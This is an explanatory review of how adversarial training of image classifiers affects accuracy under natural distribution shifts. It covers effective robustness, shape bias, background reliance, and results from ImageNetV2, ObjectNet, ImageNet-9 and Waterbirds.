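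Taori and colleagues therefore compared each network with the score that a standard network of the same clean accuracy would be expected to reach. They took 78 standard networks, from AlexNet to much more accurate designs, and plotted accuracy on the original images against accuracy on the shifted ones. The points lay close to a straight line once both accuracies were on the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the range so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. With $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for accuracy on the original images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for accuracy on the shifted ones, the fitted line gives an expected accuracy β, and effective robustness ρ is whatever a network achieves beyond it:

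$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A network can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice, if the training that produced it lowered both accuracies. The paper therefore adds relative robustness τ, the plain difference in shifted accuracy between a network $f'$ with a robustness intervention and the same network $f$ without it:

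$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the fitted line have $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, and let a standard network with 76% clean accuracy lie exactly on it. Its logit is 1.153, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.653, and converting back gives 65.8% on the shifted images. An adversarially trained version has 62% clean accuracy and scores 50.5% on the shifted images. The line predicts 49.7% for a network with 62% clean accuracy, so

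$$\rho = 50.5 - 49.7 = +0.8 \text{ points}, \qquad \tau = 50.5 - 65.8 = -15.3 \text{ points}$$

The adversarially trained network is slightly more accurate on the new images than its clean accuracy predicts, but it makes many more mistakes on them than the network it would replace. The first comparison, ρ, helps show whether adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to a change of dataset, while the second, τ, helps a developer choose between the two networks.

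The approach depends on how well the line fits. For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set, the fit was almost perfect, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal classifier would not lose accuracy between them. The linear relationship is not guaranteed, however. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which accuracy on the original and shifted data move in opposite directions. In those cases, a network's lower clean accuracy would not explain a poor score on new data.

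### Re-collected photographs

The table shows ImageNetV2 results for some of the networks that Taori and colleagues tested. The last column gives average accuracy over a large collection of synthetic corruptions, including the ImageNet-C types.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Corruption average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | −0.8 | 41.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 | 32.4% |
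| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 | 23.9% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 62.3% | +0.6 | 35.8% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial, with denoising layers | 68.3% | −0.1 | 40.9% |
| ShuffleNet (a small network), standard | 60.6% | −0.3 | 23.6% |

Every adversarially trained network in the table lies within 1.4 points of the line, and standard networks deviate from it by similar amounts. Adversarial training therefore has little effect on ImageNetV2 accuracy beyond the drop expected from lower clean accuracy. For the ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy falls by almost 14 points.

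In the corruption column, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 9 points worse than the standard ResNet-50 but 9 points better than ShuffleNet, whose clean accuracy is close to its own. So on average it handles corruptions better than its clean accuracy predicts, even on ImageNet, where earlier studies saw no gain. A developer who could deploy the standard ResNet-50 would still do better on corruptions with that model. The gain also doesn't hold for every corruption, since Taori and colleagues saw adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on low-contrast images.

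Good scores on synthetic tests only weakly predict good scores on new photographs. Among networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. There are exceptions, such as work cited by Kireev and colleagues in which better robustness to synthetic blur also helped with real blurry photographs.

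ImageNet-A is less informative about adversarial training because it contains only web photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified. As a result, networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% for its 200 categories. Most adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, so their ImageNet-A scores barely distinguish fragile networks from robust ones.

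Croce and colleagues ran a similar analysis on small images for RobustBench, using CIFAR-10-C and two sets of new images: CIFAR-10.1, which repeats the original collection procedure, and CINIC-10, which draws on a different image source. Networks with higher adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three. However, the analysis used raw accuracy, and Croce and colleagues noted that gains in adversarial accuracy often came with gains in clean accuracy. Better clean accuracy could therefore explain the whole trend on the new images, without any benefit from robustness.

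Another experiment tested whether a network's confidence drops when it sees something it was never trained on. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown house numbers, textures and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other categories, and their highest predicted probability was used to detect the unfamiliar images. Networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training detected them less well than standard networks, while those with ℓ2 training did about as well as standard ones. A system that uses low confidence to trigger a fallback could therefore miss more unfamiliar images after ℓ∞ training.

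### Video frames

Adversarial training has a clearer effect on consistency across similar video frames. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, in which people had checked that neighbouring frames look alike. From each clip they took a central frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. They counted the network as correct only if it classified every frame correctly, and compared this score with its accuracy on the central frames alone.

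| Test set | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness, ResNet-50 versions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 | −0.7 |

Adversarially trained networks gave more stable answers from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy on the central frames. Of the natural shifts, frame-to-frame variation most resembles the training objective because consecutive frames differ by small changes, although these changes aren't chosen to cause errors. But the networks were less accurate than standard ResNet-50s on the central frames, so the standard models still got more clips entirely right, by a wide margin on the first dataset and a negligible one on the second.

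Across the networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on the video tests had correlations of 0.84 and 0.70 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Its correlations with effective robustness in fog and at low contrast were between −0.50 and −0.61 when the researchers applied the corruptions in memory. Networks whose classifications are steady from one frame to the next thus tend to do badly in fog and at low contrast, and adversarially trained networks probably account for much of this pattern. For a vehicle camera, steady classification across frames would be poor evidence that the classifier can read a sign in fog.

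### Shape, texture and pictures that are not photographs

The main exception to the poor results on relative robustness is ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, such as paintings and sculptures. One adversarially trained network with denoising layers had an effective robustness of +22.7 points on it, the highest of the networks trained without extra data. Some networks trained on much larger image collections reached up to +29.1. The adversarially trained network also had a relative robustness of +5.7, so it was more accurate on ImageNet-R than its standard counterpart. Three adversarially trained networks from the same group also had positive effective and relative robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches. The denoising layers may partly explain these results. Across all the networks, effective robustness to attacks was only weakly correlated with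 effective robustness on ImageNet-R (0.30).

One explanation involves whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture. People mostly go by shape, such as an elephant's outline, while standard convolutional networks rely more on texture, such as its wrinkled grey skin. These tendencies are called shape bias and texture bias. Researchers measure them with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown an elephant's outline filled with a lion's fur, a person will usually answer "elephant", while a standard network tends towards "lion". The cue-conflict score is the share of images on which the answer matches the shape. Paintings and sketches keep an object's shape but lose its natural texture, so a network with more shape bias should cope with them better.

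Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the cue-conflict score of a ResNet-50 from 17% to 44% with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and to 43% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The rise was similar for a shallower and a wider convolutional network, and a transformer went from 26% to 47%. People scored 78%. The score counts only answers that match the shape, so it doesn't distinguish texture answers from other wrong answers. The networks' mistakes also became somewhat more like people's. Error consistency, which measures how often a network and a person get the same images wrong beyond what chance would produce, rose from 17.9 to 23.9 for the ℓ2 network.

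Although ℓ2 adversarial training made the models rely more on shape, it lowered their mean accuracy across all the distorted and redrawn test sets, by 1.5 points for the ResNet-50, 3.4 for the shallower network and 2.5 for the wider one. These averages combine gains and losses, and the paper doesn't separate out the losses that lower clean accuracy would cause anyway. A rough way to do so is to add a comparison with a standard ResNet-18, which is also less accurate on ImageNet than a standard ResNet-50.

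| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial (ℓ2) | ResNet-18, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.8% | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Repainted in another picture's style | 34.4% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Mildly scrambled local structure (eidolon I) | 49.1% | 66.1% | 47.5% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 59.0% |
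| Power-equalised | 70.7% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 63.8% | 68.4% |
| High-pass filtered | 33.7% | 26.2% | 32.7% |
| **Mean of all test sets** | 54.5% | 53.0% | 51.0% |

The gains on silhouettes and repainted images fit the shape explanation, as texture is missing or misleading in both. The adversarially trained network also does much better on scrambled images. On sketches it trails the standard ResNet-50 by 2 points. That gap is no more than its lower clean accuracy would suggest, since it matches ResNet-18 on sketches despite being 7 points behind it on clean ImageNet. The same goes for power-equalised images.

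The adversarially trained network scores 5 to 6 points below ResNet-18 on rotated and high-pass images. Its lower clean accuracy might explain part of this gap but can't easily explain all of it, because the two networks are less than 3 points apart on undistorted colour and greyscale images from the 16 test categories. Only the loss on low-contrast images clearly goes beyond clean accuracy, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores less than half of what ResNet-18 does. A single smaller network is a cruder basis for comparison than a line through 78 networks.

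The sketches come from the same collection that Taori and colleagues used, but here adversarial training brought no outright gain. The denoising networks were larger and tested on all thousand categories, and either difference could have affected the result. Relying on shape seems to help most when texture is absent or wrong, and it does not help when the outline is faint, as in fog.

### Does the protection against attacks survive a shift?

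These results concern ordinary accuracy on new images. Adversarial accuracy may also change on new images, but researchers almost always measure it on the original test set. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, on shifted images as well. For CIFAR-10 they used four sets of newly collected or redrawn images and the usual 15 corruptions, with the same attack budget as in training. The score for shifted data is the mean of two averages, one over the new datasets and one over the corruptions.

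Adversarial accuracy fell under distribution shift by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 20 points for CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 27 points for ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Some shifts caused much larger drops. The ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 lost 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 38 on artistic renditions.

| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy, original → shifted | Adversarial accuracy, original → shifted | Share of adversarial accuracy kept |
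|---|---|---|---|
| Highest adversarial accuracy | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 63% |
| HAT | 88.1% → 69.4% | 60.9% → 35.1% | 58% |
| TRADES, a widely used variant | 84.9% → 66.5% | 52.6% → 31.6% | 60% |
| One-step training | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 58% |

Each of the four networks in the table keeps about 60% of its adversarial accuracy and about 80% of its clean accuracy under the shift. Li and colleagues concluded that networks with higher adversarial accuracy lose more of it, which is true in percentage points, but the proportions barely differ. The best network on the original images is also the best on the shifted ones. Its protection is still much weaker than the published figure suggests, as an attacker defeats it on more than half of the shifted images.

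Averages can mislead here too, even for noise, where adversarial training is supposed to be strongest. HAT, a variant of adversarial training, lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. It lost similar amounts under the other kinds of noise.

Adversarial accuracy on shifted images also followed a linear trend for most shifts, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Researchers had seen a similar trend in RobustBench, but Li and colleagues argued that three CIFAR-10 shifts and 39 networks of similar design were too few to establish it. The larger collection makes the trend more convincing, though the fit was relatively poor for fog, contrast and noise, and the networks that deviated from it were mostly high-performing.

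Li and colleagues used the line to define an adversarial version of effective robustness, which replaces ordinary accuracy with adversarial accuracy. For the ordinary version, they fitted the baseline to a collection made up mostly of adversarially trained networks, whereas Taori and colleagues had used only standard ones. A plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an effective robustness of −1.1 points, so it did slightly worse on shifted images than comparable robust networks. This figure doesn't measure how it compares with standard training.

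A network can be accurate on shifted images and have no adversarial robustness. PLAT, an entry by Kireev and colleagues on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, had 94.7% clean accuracy and 80.3% accuracy on shifted images, better than every network in the table above. Its adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was 0.1% on the original images and zero on the shifted ones. Kireev and colleagues built PLAT for corruptions, so it didn't fail at its purpose, but these results show how much adversarial accuracy such a design may give up.

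Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust networks agreed on attacked images. Agreement on the original data closely predicted agreement on the shifted data, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 under impulse noise. Earlier work had used such agreement to estimate ordinary accuracy from unlabelled images, and this result suggests that developers could estimate adversarial accuracy the same way.

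They also extended the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect adversarial accuracy on the original images. It would reach 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ attack, 71% under ℓ2 attack, and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These are long extrapolations, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ group reached only about 71% on the original images. A new training method could also produce networks that don't follow the same trend. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was roughly 0.1, so if the trend held, 10 more points of adversarial accuracy on the original images would add about one point in fog.

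## Does adversarial training make models rely more on backgrounds?

Objects are usually photographed in typical surroundings, and a classifier can learn the surroundings along with the object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training makes classifiers depend more on the surroundings. If they are right, an adversarially trained network should do worse on a familiar object in an unusual place, even when the picture is sharp and well lit. Their evidence is fairly good for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training, and lower clean accuracy could also explain the results of some of their tests.

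### Core features, spurious features and correlation shift

Core features, such as the bill in a photograph of a duck, determine the label, while spurious features, such as the pond, only accompany it in the training data. A classifier that relies on the pond does well as long as ducks appear on ponds, but it may fail on a duck in a car park.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this kind of change a correlation shift. The same features occur in the training and test data, but their relation to the label differs. They separate it from diversity shift, in which the test data contain features that never occurred in training, such as an unfamiliar style of drawing. If $z$ is a feature that doesn't determine the label $y$, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities in the training and test data, they measure correlation shift as

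$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\left|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\right|\,dz$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of such features that occur in both datasets. The sum measures how much the label's probability given the feature has changed, and the square root reduces the influence of features that are rare in either dataset. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if ponds go with ducks exactly as often in the test photographs as in the training ones.

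Correlation shift can be hard to see. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial amount of it between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although the two datasets look alike to people.

### A linear model and the dual-norm penalty

Moayeri and colleagues start from a model simple enough to solve. The target $Y$ is a number, and the input $X$ is a list of normally distributed features, some core and some spurious:

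$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}} \rangle + W$$

The brackets denote the sum of each feature times its weight, and $W$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The ideal weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero on every spurious feature. Spurious features are correlated with core ones but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known, so standard training with unlimited data would put no weight on them.

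An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the prediction by $\langle \delta, \theta \rangle$. Within a budget of ε, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so the worst squared error on one example is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\left(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\right)^2 = \left(\left|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle\right| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

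Averaging this over the normally distributed data gives Theorem 1:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error of the weights $\theta$. With no attacker, ε is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_\theta^2$. Otherwise, the training objective also penalizes the size of the weights.

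If the attacker's norm is $\ell_p$, the penalty uses the dual norm $\ell_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move every feature by ε at once, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Against an ℓ1 attacker, whose changes to all the features must add up to no more than ε, it is the largest absolute value among the weights.

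### A two-feature example

A linear model with one core feature and one spurious feature that usually has about the same value can put all its weight on the core feature, (1, 0), or spread it evenly, (0.5, 0.5). If both choices fit the data equally well, adversarial training favors the one with the smaller penalty. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the penalty is proportional to the length of the weight vector, which is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ for the even weights and 1 for the core-only weights, so the model benefits from using the spurious feature. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both, so the model gains nothing from the spurious feature.

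Multiplying the spurious feature by three changes the ℓ∞ result. A weight of 1/6 now has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 had before, so the penalty falls to $0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67$. The model can use the larger feature at less risk because the attacker's budget has stayed the same.

In practice the fit also matters, because the spurious feature is the worse predictor. The last two columns of this table use the complete formula with a budget of 0.5. The calculations assume that both features have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.9, and that the noise $W$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in Moayeri and colleagues' simulations.

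| Attacker | Penalty, core only | Penalty, spread evenly | Loss, core only | Loss, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without an attacker, the core-only weights are clearly better. Against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5, the even weights are slightly better, but at 0.3 the core-only weights are still better, by 0.15 to 0.19. Adversarial training therefore favors the even weights, despite their worse fit, only when the attack is strong enough.

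Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved a version with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ training, the spurious features gained weight only when their scale was larger than that of the core features. They explain the result as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole budget to perturb them, which leaves the spurious features undisturbed and so more useful to the model.

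They then randomly changed the relation between the core and spurious features to imitate a correlation shift. Models trained on all the features lost more accuracy than models trained only on the core ones, even where the all-feature models had performed better before the shift.

Moayeri and colleagues list two limits of the theorem. First, it assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, but in a photograph they may be entangled, as when an object's colour is the spurious feature. They argue that the assumption is still fair for backgrounds. Second, the theorem is about the adversarial training loss averaged over all possible data, so it doesn't cover what training achieves with a finite number of examples. The theorem is also about a linear model and applies to deep networks only by analogy, so the evidence for real classifiers comes from the experiments.

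### ImageNet-C against ObjectNet

The main experiments used 20 adversarially trained networks that other researchers had released, one for each combination of two designs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and ten perturbation budgets. Five budgets were in ℓ2, from 0.25 to 5, and five were in ℓ∞, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baseline was a standard network of each design.

Moayeri and colleagues first compared two kinds of shift. They reasoned that the corruptions in ImageNet-C damage both object and background, and so preserve the correlation between them. ObjectNet, which shares 113 categories with ImageNet, breaks that correlation. Its creators asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on the shifted images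 by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly constant on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for adversarially trained networks. They concluded that adversarial training hurts robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

The word "only" is too strong, because their ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but leave out weather corruptions, including fog, where adversarially trained networks do worst on CIFAR-10-C. The figures include contrast only as part of an average.

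The ratio is also a weak way to adjust for clean accuracy, because under the logit-scale trend used to measure effective robustness, less accurate standard networks tend to have lower ratios too. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports about 24% accuracy on ObjectNet for a standard baseline. If its clean accuracy is 76%, the ratio is 0.32. Assuming a trend line with a slope of 1, a standard network with 63% clean accuracy would score about 14.5% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.23. The real slope may differ, but a falling ratio could reflect lower clean accuracy without any extra reliance on backgrounds.

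By the same reasoning, the constant ratio on ImageNet-C is better than clean accuracy predicts, as Taori and colleagues found for corruptions. ObjectNet also changes the object's angle, so it can't isolate the effect of the background.

### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by changing the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs while keeping the objects the same. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from the same class, so a fish still appears in front of a scene typical of fish. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it doesn't indicate the label. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between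 the two versions. Both have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the effects of these flaws largely cancel out in the gap.

Backgrounds in this dataset carry a lot of information about the object's class. Networks trained on images with the object removed reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy on the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard network predict the background's class.

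Moayeri and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. This is the largest contrast they quote, and it comes from the largest ℓ2 budget, which also reduced clean ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%.

Lower clean accuracy also matters, because more accurate standard networks tend to rely less on backgrounds. The figures below are for standard networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, with the relative drop calculated from the networks' accuracies.

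| Standard network | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, small version | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 19.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 7.3% |

The small MobileNet, which was not adversarially trained, loses as large a share of its accuracy as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Network design also matters, since EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy but one drop is twice the other. Moayeri and colleagues compared networks of the same design, which controls for design but not for accuracy. A standard network as inaccurate as their robust ones might also have shown a large drop.

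Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce the background gap with adversarial training and reported that it did not help. Training on Mixed-Rand images nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

### Waterbirds, and the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training

Waterbirds is a dataset of images of birds pasted onto landscapes, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The landscape matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds, so that the networks would stay adversarially robust. They measured the gap in accuracy between matched and mismatched images.

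They also used two datasets that mark which pixels belong to the object or to its core features: RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all thousand ImageNet categories. They added noise to one region at a time and compared how much accuracy fell. A network that loses more accuracy from noise in the background than from noise on the object depends heavily on the background.

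| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: networks with a larger background gap than the standard one | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: networks with a larger gap than the standard one | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | falls as the budget grows | falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to core features | falls as the budget grows | no such fall |

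Nearly all the ℓ2 results are in the same direction. The ℓ∞ counts on ImageNet-9 are what we would expect if adversarial training had no consistent effect.

Clean accuracy can't easily explain this difference between the norms. Moayeri and colleagues point out that each ℓ2 network has an ℓ∞ counterpart of similar clean accuracy, and for ResNet-50 the two are within 2 points. The ℓ∞ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs, so if low accuracy were the main cause of background reliance, ℓ∞ training should have produced more of it. It produced less, as the theory predicts. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the dual-norm account.

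Moayeri and colleagues attribute the Salient ImageNet-1M result to the scale of the spurious features. With ten very different classes, an attacker has to change a background a lot before it suggests the wrong class. With a thousand similar categories, a small change is enough, so the spurious features are effectively small and ℓ∞ training doesn't encourage the model to rely on them. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured the scale of a background feature in a real network.

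Further tests on a wider ResNet-50 and five other designs gave mostly similar results. For the wider network, the background gap on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger with an ℓ2 budget of 5 than with standard training. But in some cases ℓ∞ training produced a smaller gap than standard training. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that less accurate networks have less accuracy to lose, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain such reductions.

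Adversarially trained networks can rely more on backgrounds and still have a stronger shape bias, which *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found on ImageNet. Tests of shape bias reveal little about how a network uses the scenery around an object. Like an object's shape, a stretch of water or a horizon is a large, coarse pattern that small changes to the pixels can't erase.

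### Spurious features that raise adversarial accuracy

If adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, then backgrounds should help networks withstand attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial clue to CIFAR-10. They tinted most images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and varied how reliably the tint matched the class. They used standard training, then attacked the networks on test images that had the same relation between tint and class.

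Clean accuracy rose as the tint became more reliable, and accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 levels. That is eight times the usual ℓ∞ test limit for CIFAR-10, which may explain why the attacks did not remove it.

They repeated the test with real backgrounds, further training the networks on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand and testing each on the same kind of images. The Mixed-Same networks, which had informative backgrounds, were more accurate, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack than on clean images. Part of a network's high adversarial accuracy on the original test set may therefore come from backgrounds, and that part would not carry over to images whose backgrounds differ.

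Earlier work had often blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues' results show that this isn't true of all of them.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) accept that the trade-off exists but argue that it depends on the data. They study classification with two features: a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with probability ζ. Each feature's separability is how far apart its two clusters of values lie relative to their spread.

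The attack in adversarial training changes after every update, which makes the process hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Use its gradient to perturb every training example once, within the budget.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed examples.
4. Test both classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time, and compare their accuracy.

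The second classifier was less accurate than the first under both norms when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, which agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. With ℓ∞ perturbations, however, the second classifier did better under moderate bias, where the spurious feature is only loosely tied to the label, and under strong bias when the core feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent gain, and Wang and colleagues attributed the few isolated improvements to noise.

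A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each feature has a spread of 1, and its clusters lie at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. An ℓ∞ attacker pushes both features towards the wrong label by ε. The core feature's average signal falls from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1 - \varepsilon$. The spurious feature sometimes points the wrong way, so its average signal starts at only $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$, and it also falls by ε. The same loss is a larger share of the weaker signal. The three invented cases below use ε = 0.1.

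| Case | Core signal, before → after | Spurious signal, before → after | Feature that loses the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias (ζ = 0.6), equal clusters | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | Spurious |
| Strong bias (ζ = 0.95), core easier to separate | 3.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | Spurious |
| Strong bias (ζ = 0.95), spurious easier to separate | 1.0 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 2.6 | Core |

The first two cases favour the core feature and the third favours the spurious one. An ℓ2 attacker instead divides its budget between the features in proportion to the classifier's weights. If the classifier already relies mainly on the core feature, the attacker perturbs that feature most, which makes the spurious one relatively more useful.

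The two theories also make different assumptions about standard training. In Moayeri and colleagues' regression model, standard training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase that weight. In Wang and colleagues' model, the core feature is noisy and a standard classifier already uses the spurious one, so adversarial training can reduce that reliance. Wang and colleagues' model is closer to real image classifiers, which use backgrounds after standard training. It could explain why the background gap shrank in some wide networks under ℓ∞ training.

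So far this is only a possibility. Wang and colleagues tested their analysis on synthetic data with two normally distributed features and a linear classifier. They also ran ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at every step, on the same kind of data and found a similar pattern. They say that they still lack a complete theory of this multi-step process and that separability is hard to measure in real images. There is therefore no simple way to tell whether a given set of photographs falls in the helpful or the harmful regime.

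### An object in an unfamiliar place

A classifier shown a familiar object against a new background loses any help the usual background gave it. If the new background is typical of another category, it also favours a wrong answer. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds test this second case. On ImageNet-9, for every 100 objects a standard ResNet-50 gets right against matching backgrounds, it would get about 90 right against random ones. The network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 would get about 81.

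The theory predicts that the extra loss grows with the training budget, and the gaps on both datasets almost always did. For ℓ∞ training, the prediction depends on how large and how reliable the background clue is, and the experiments don't establish even the direction of the effect.

Relying on backgrounds could cause errors even in ordinary scenes. High speed limits usually appear beside motorways and low ones in towns, so a traffic sign classifier might learn to use the road as well as the number. A temporary low limit at motorway roadworks would then be a correlation shift, because the sign and the road are each familiar but rarely appear together. No study described here has tested this with signs.

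Newer tests use generative models to create unfamiliar backgrounds. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) keeps each object and uses a diffusion model to generate a new background around it. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 85.5% when the backgrounds had unusual textures. Adversarially trained networks also lost significant accuracy on natural background changes, and Malik and colleagues concluded that their robustness does not transfer to such shifts. Since standard networks lose accuracy too, the drop alone doesn't show that adversarial training made models more sensitive to background changes.

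The robust networks' accuracy on backgrounds optimised to cause errors improved as the training budget grew. However, Malik and colleagues had optimised these backgrounds against a standard ResNet-50, not the robust networks. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how the robust networks handle ordinary new places, where they did poorly.

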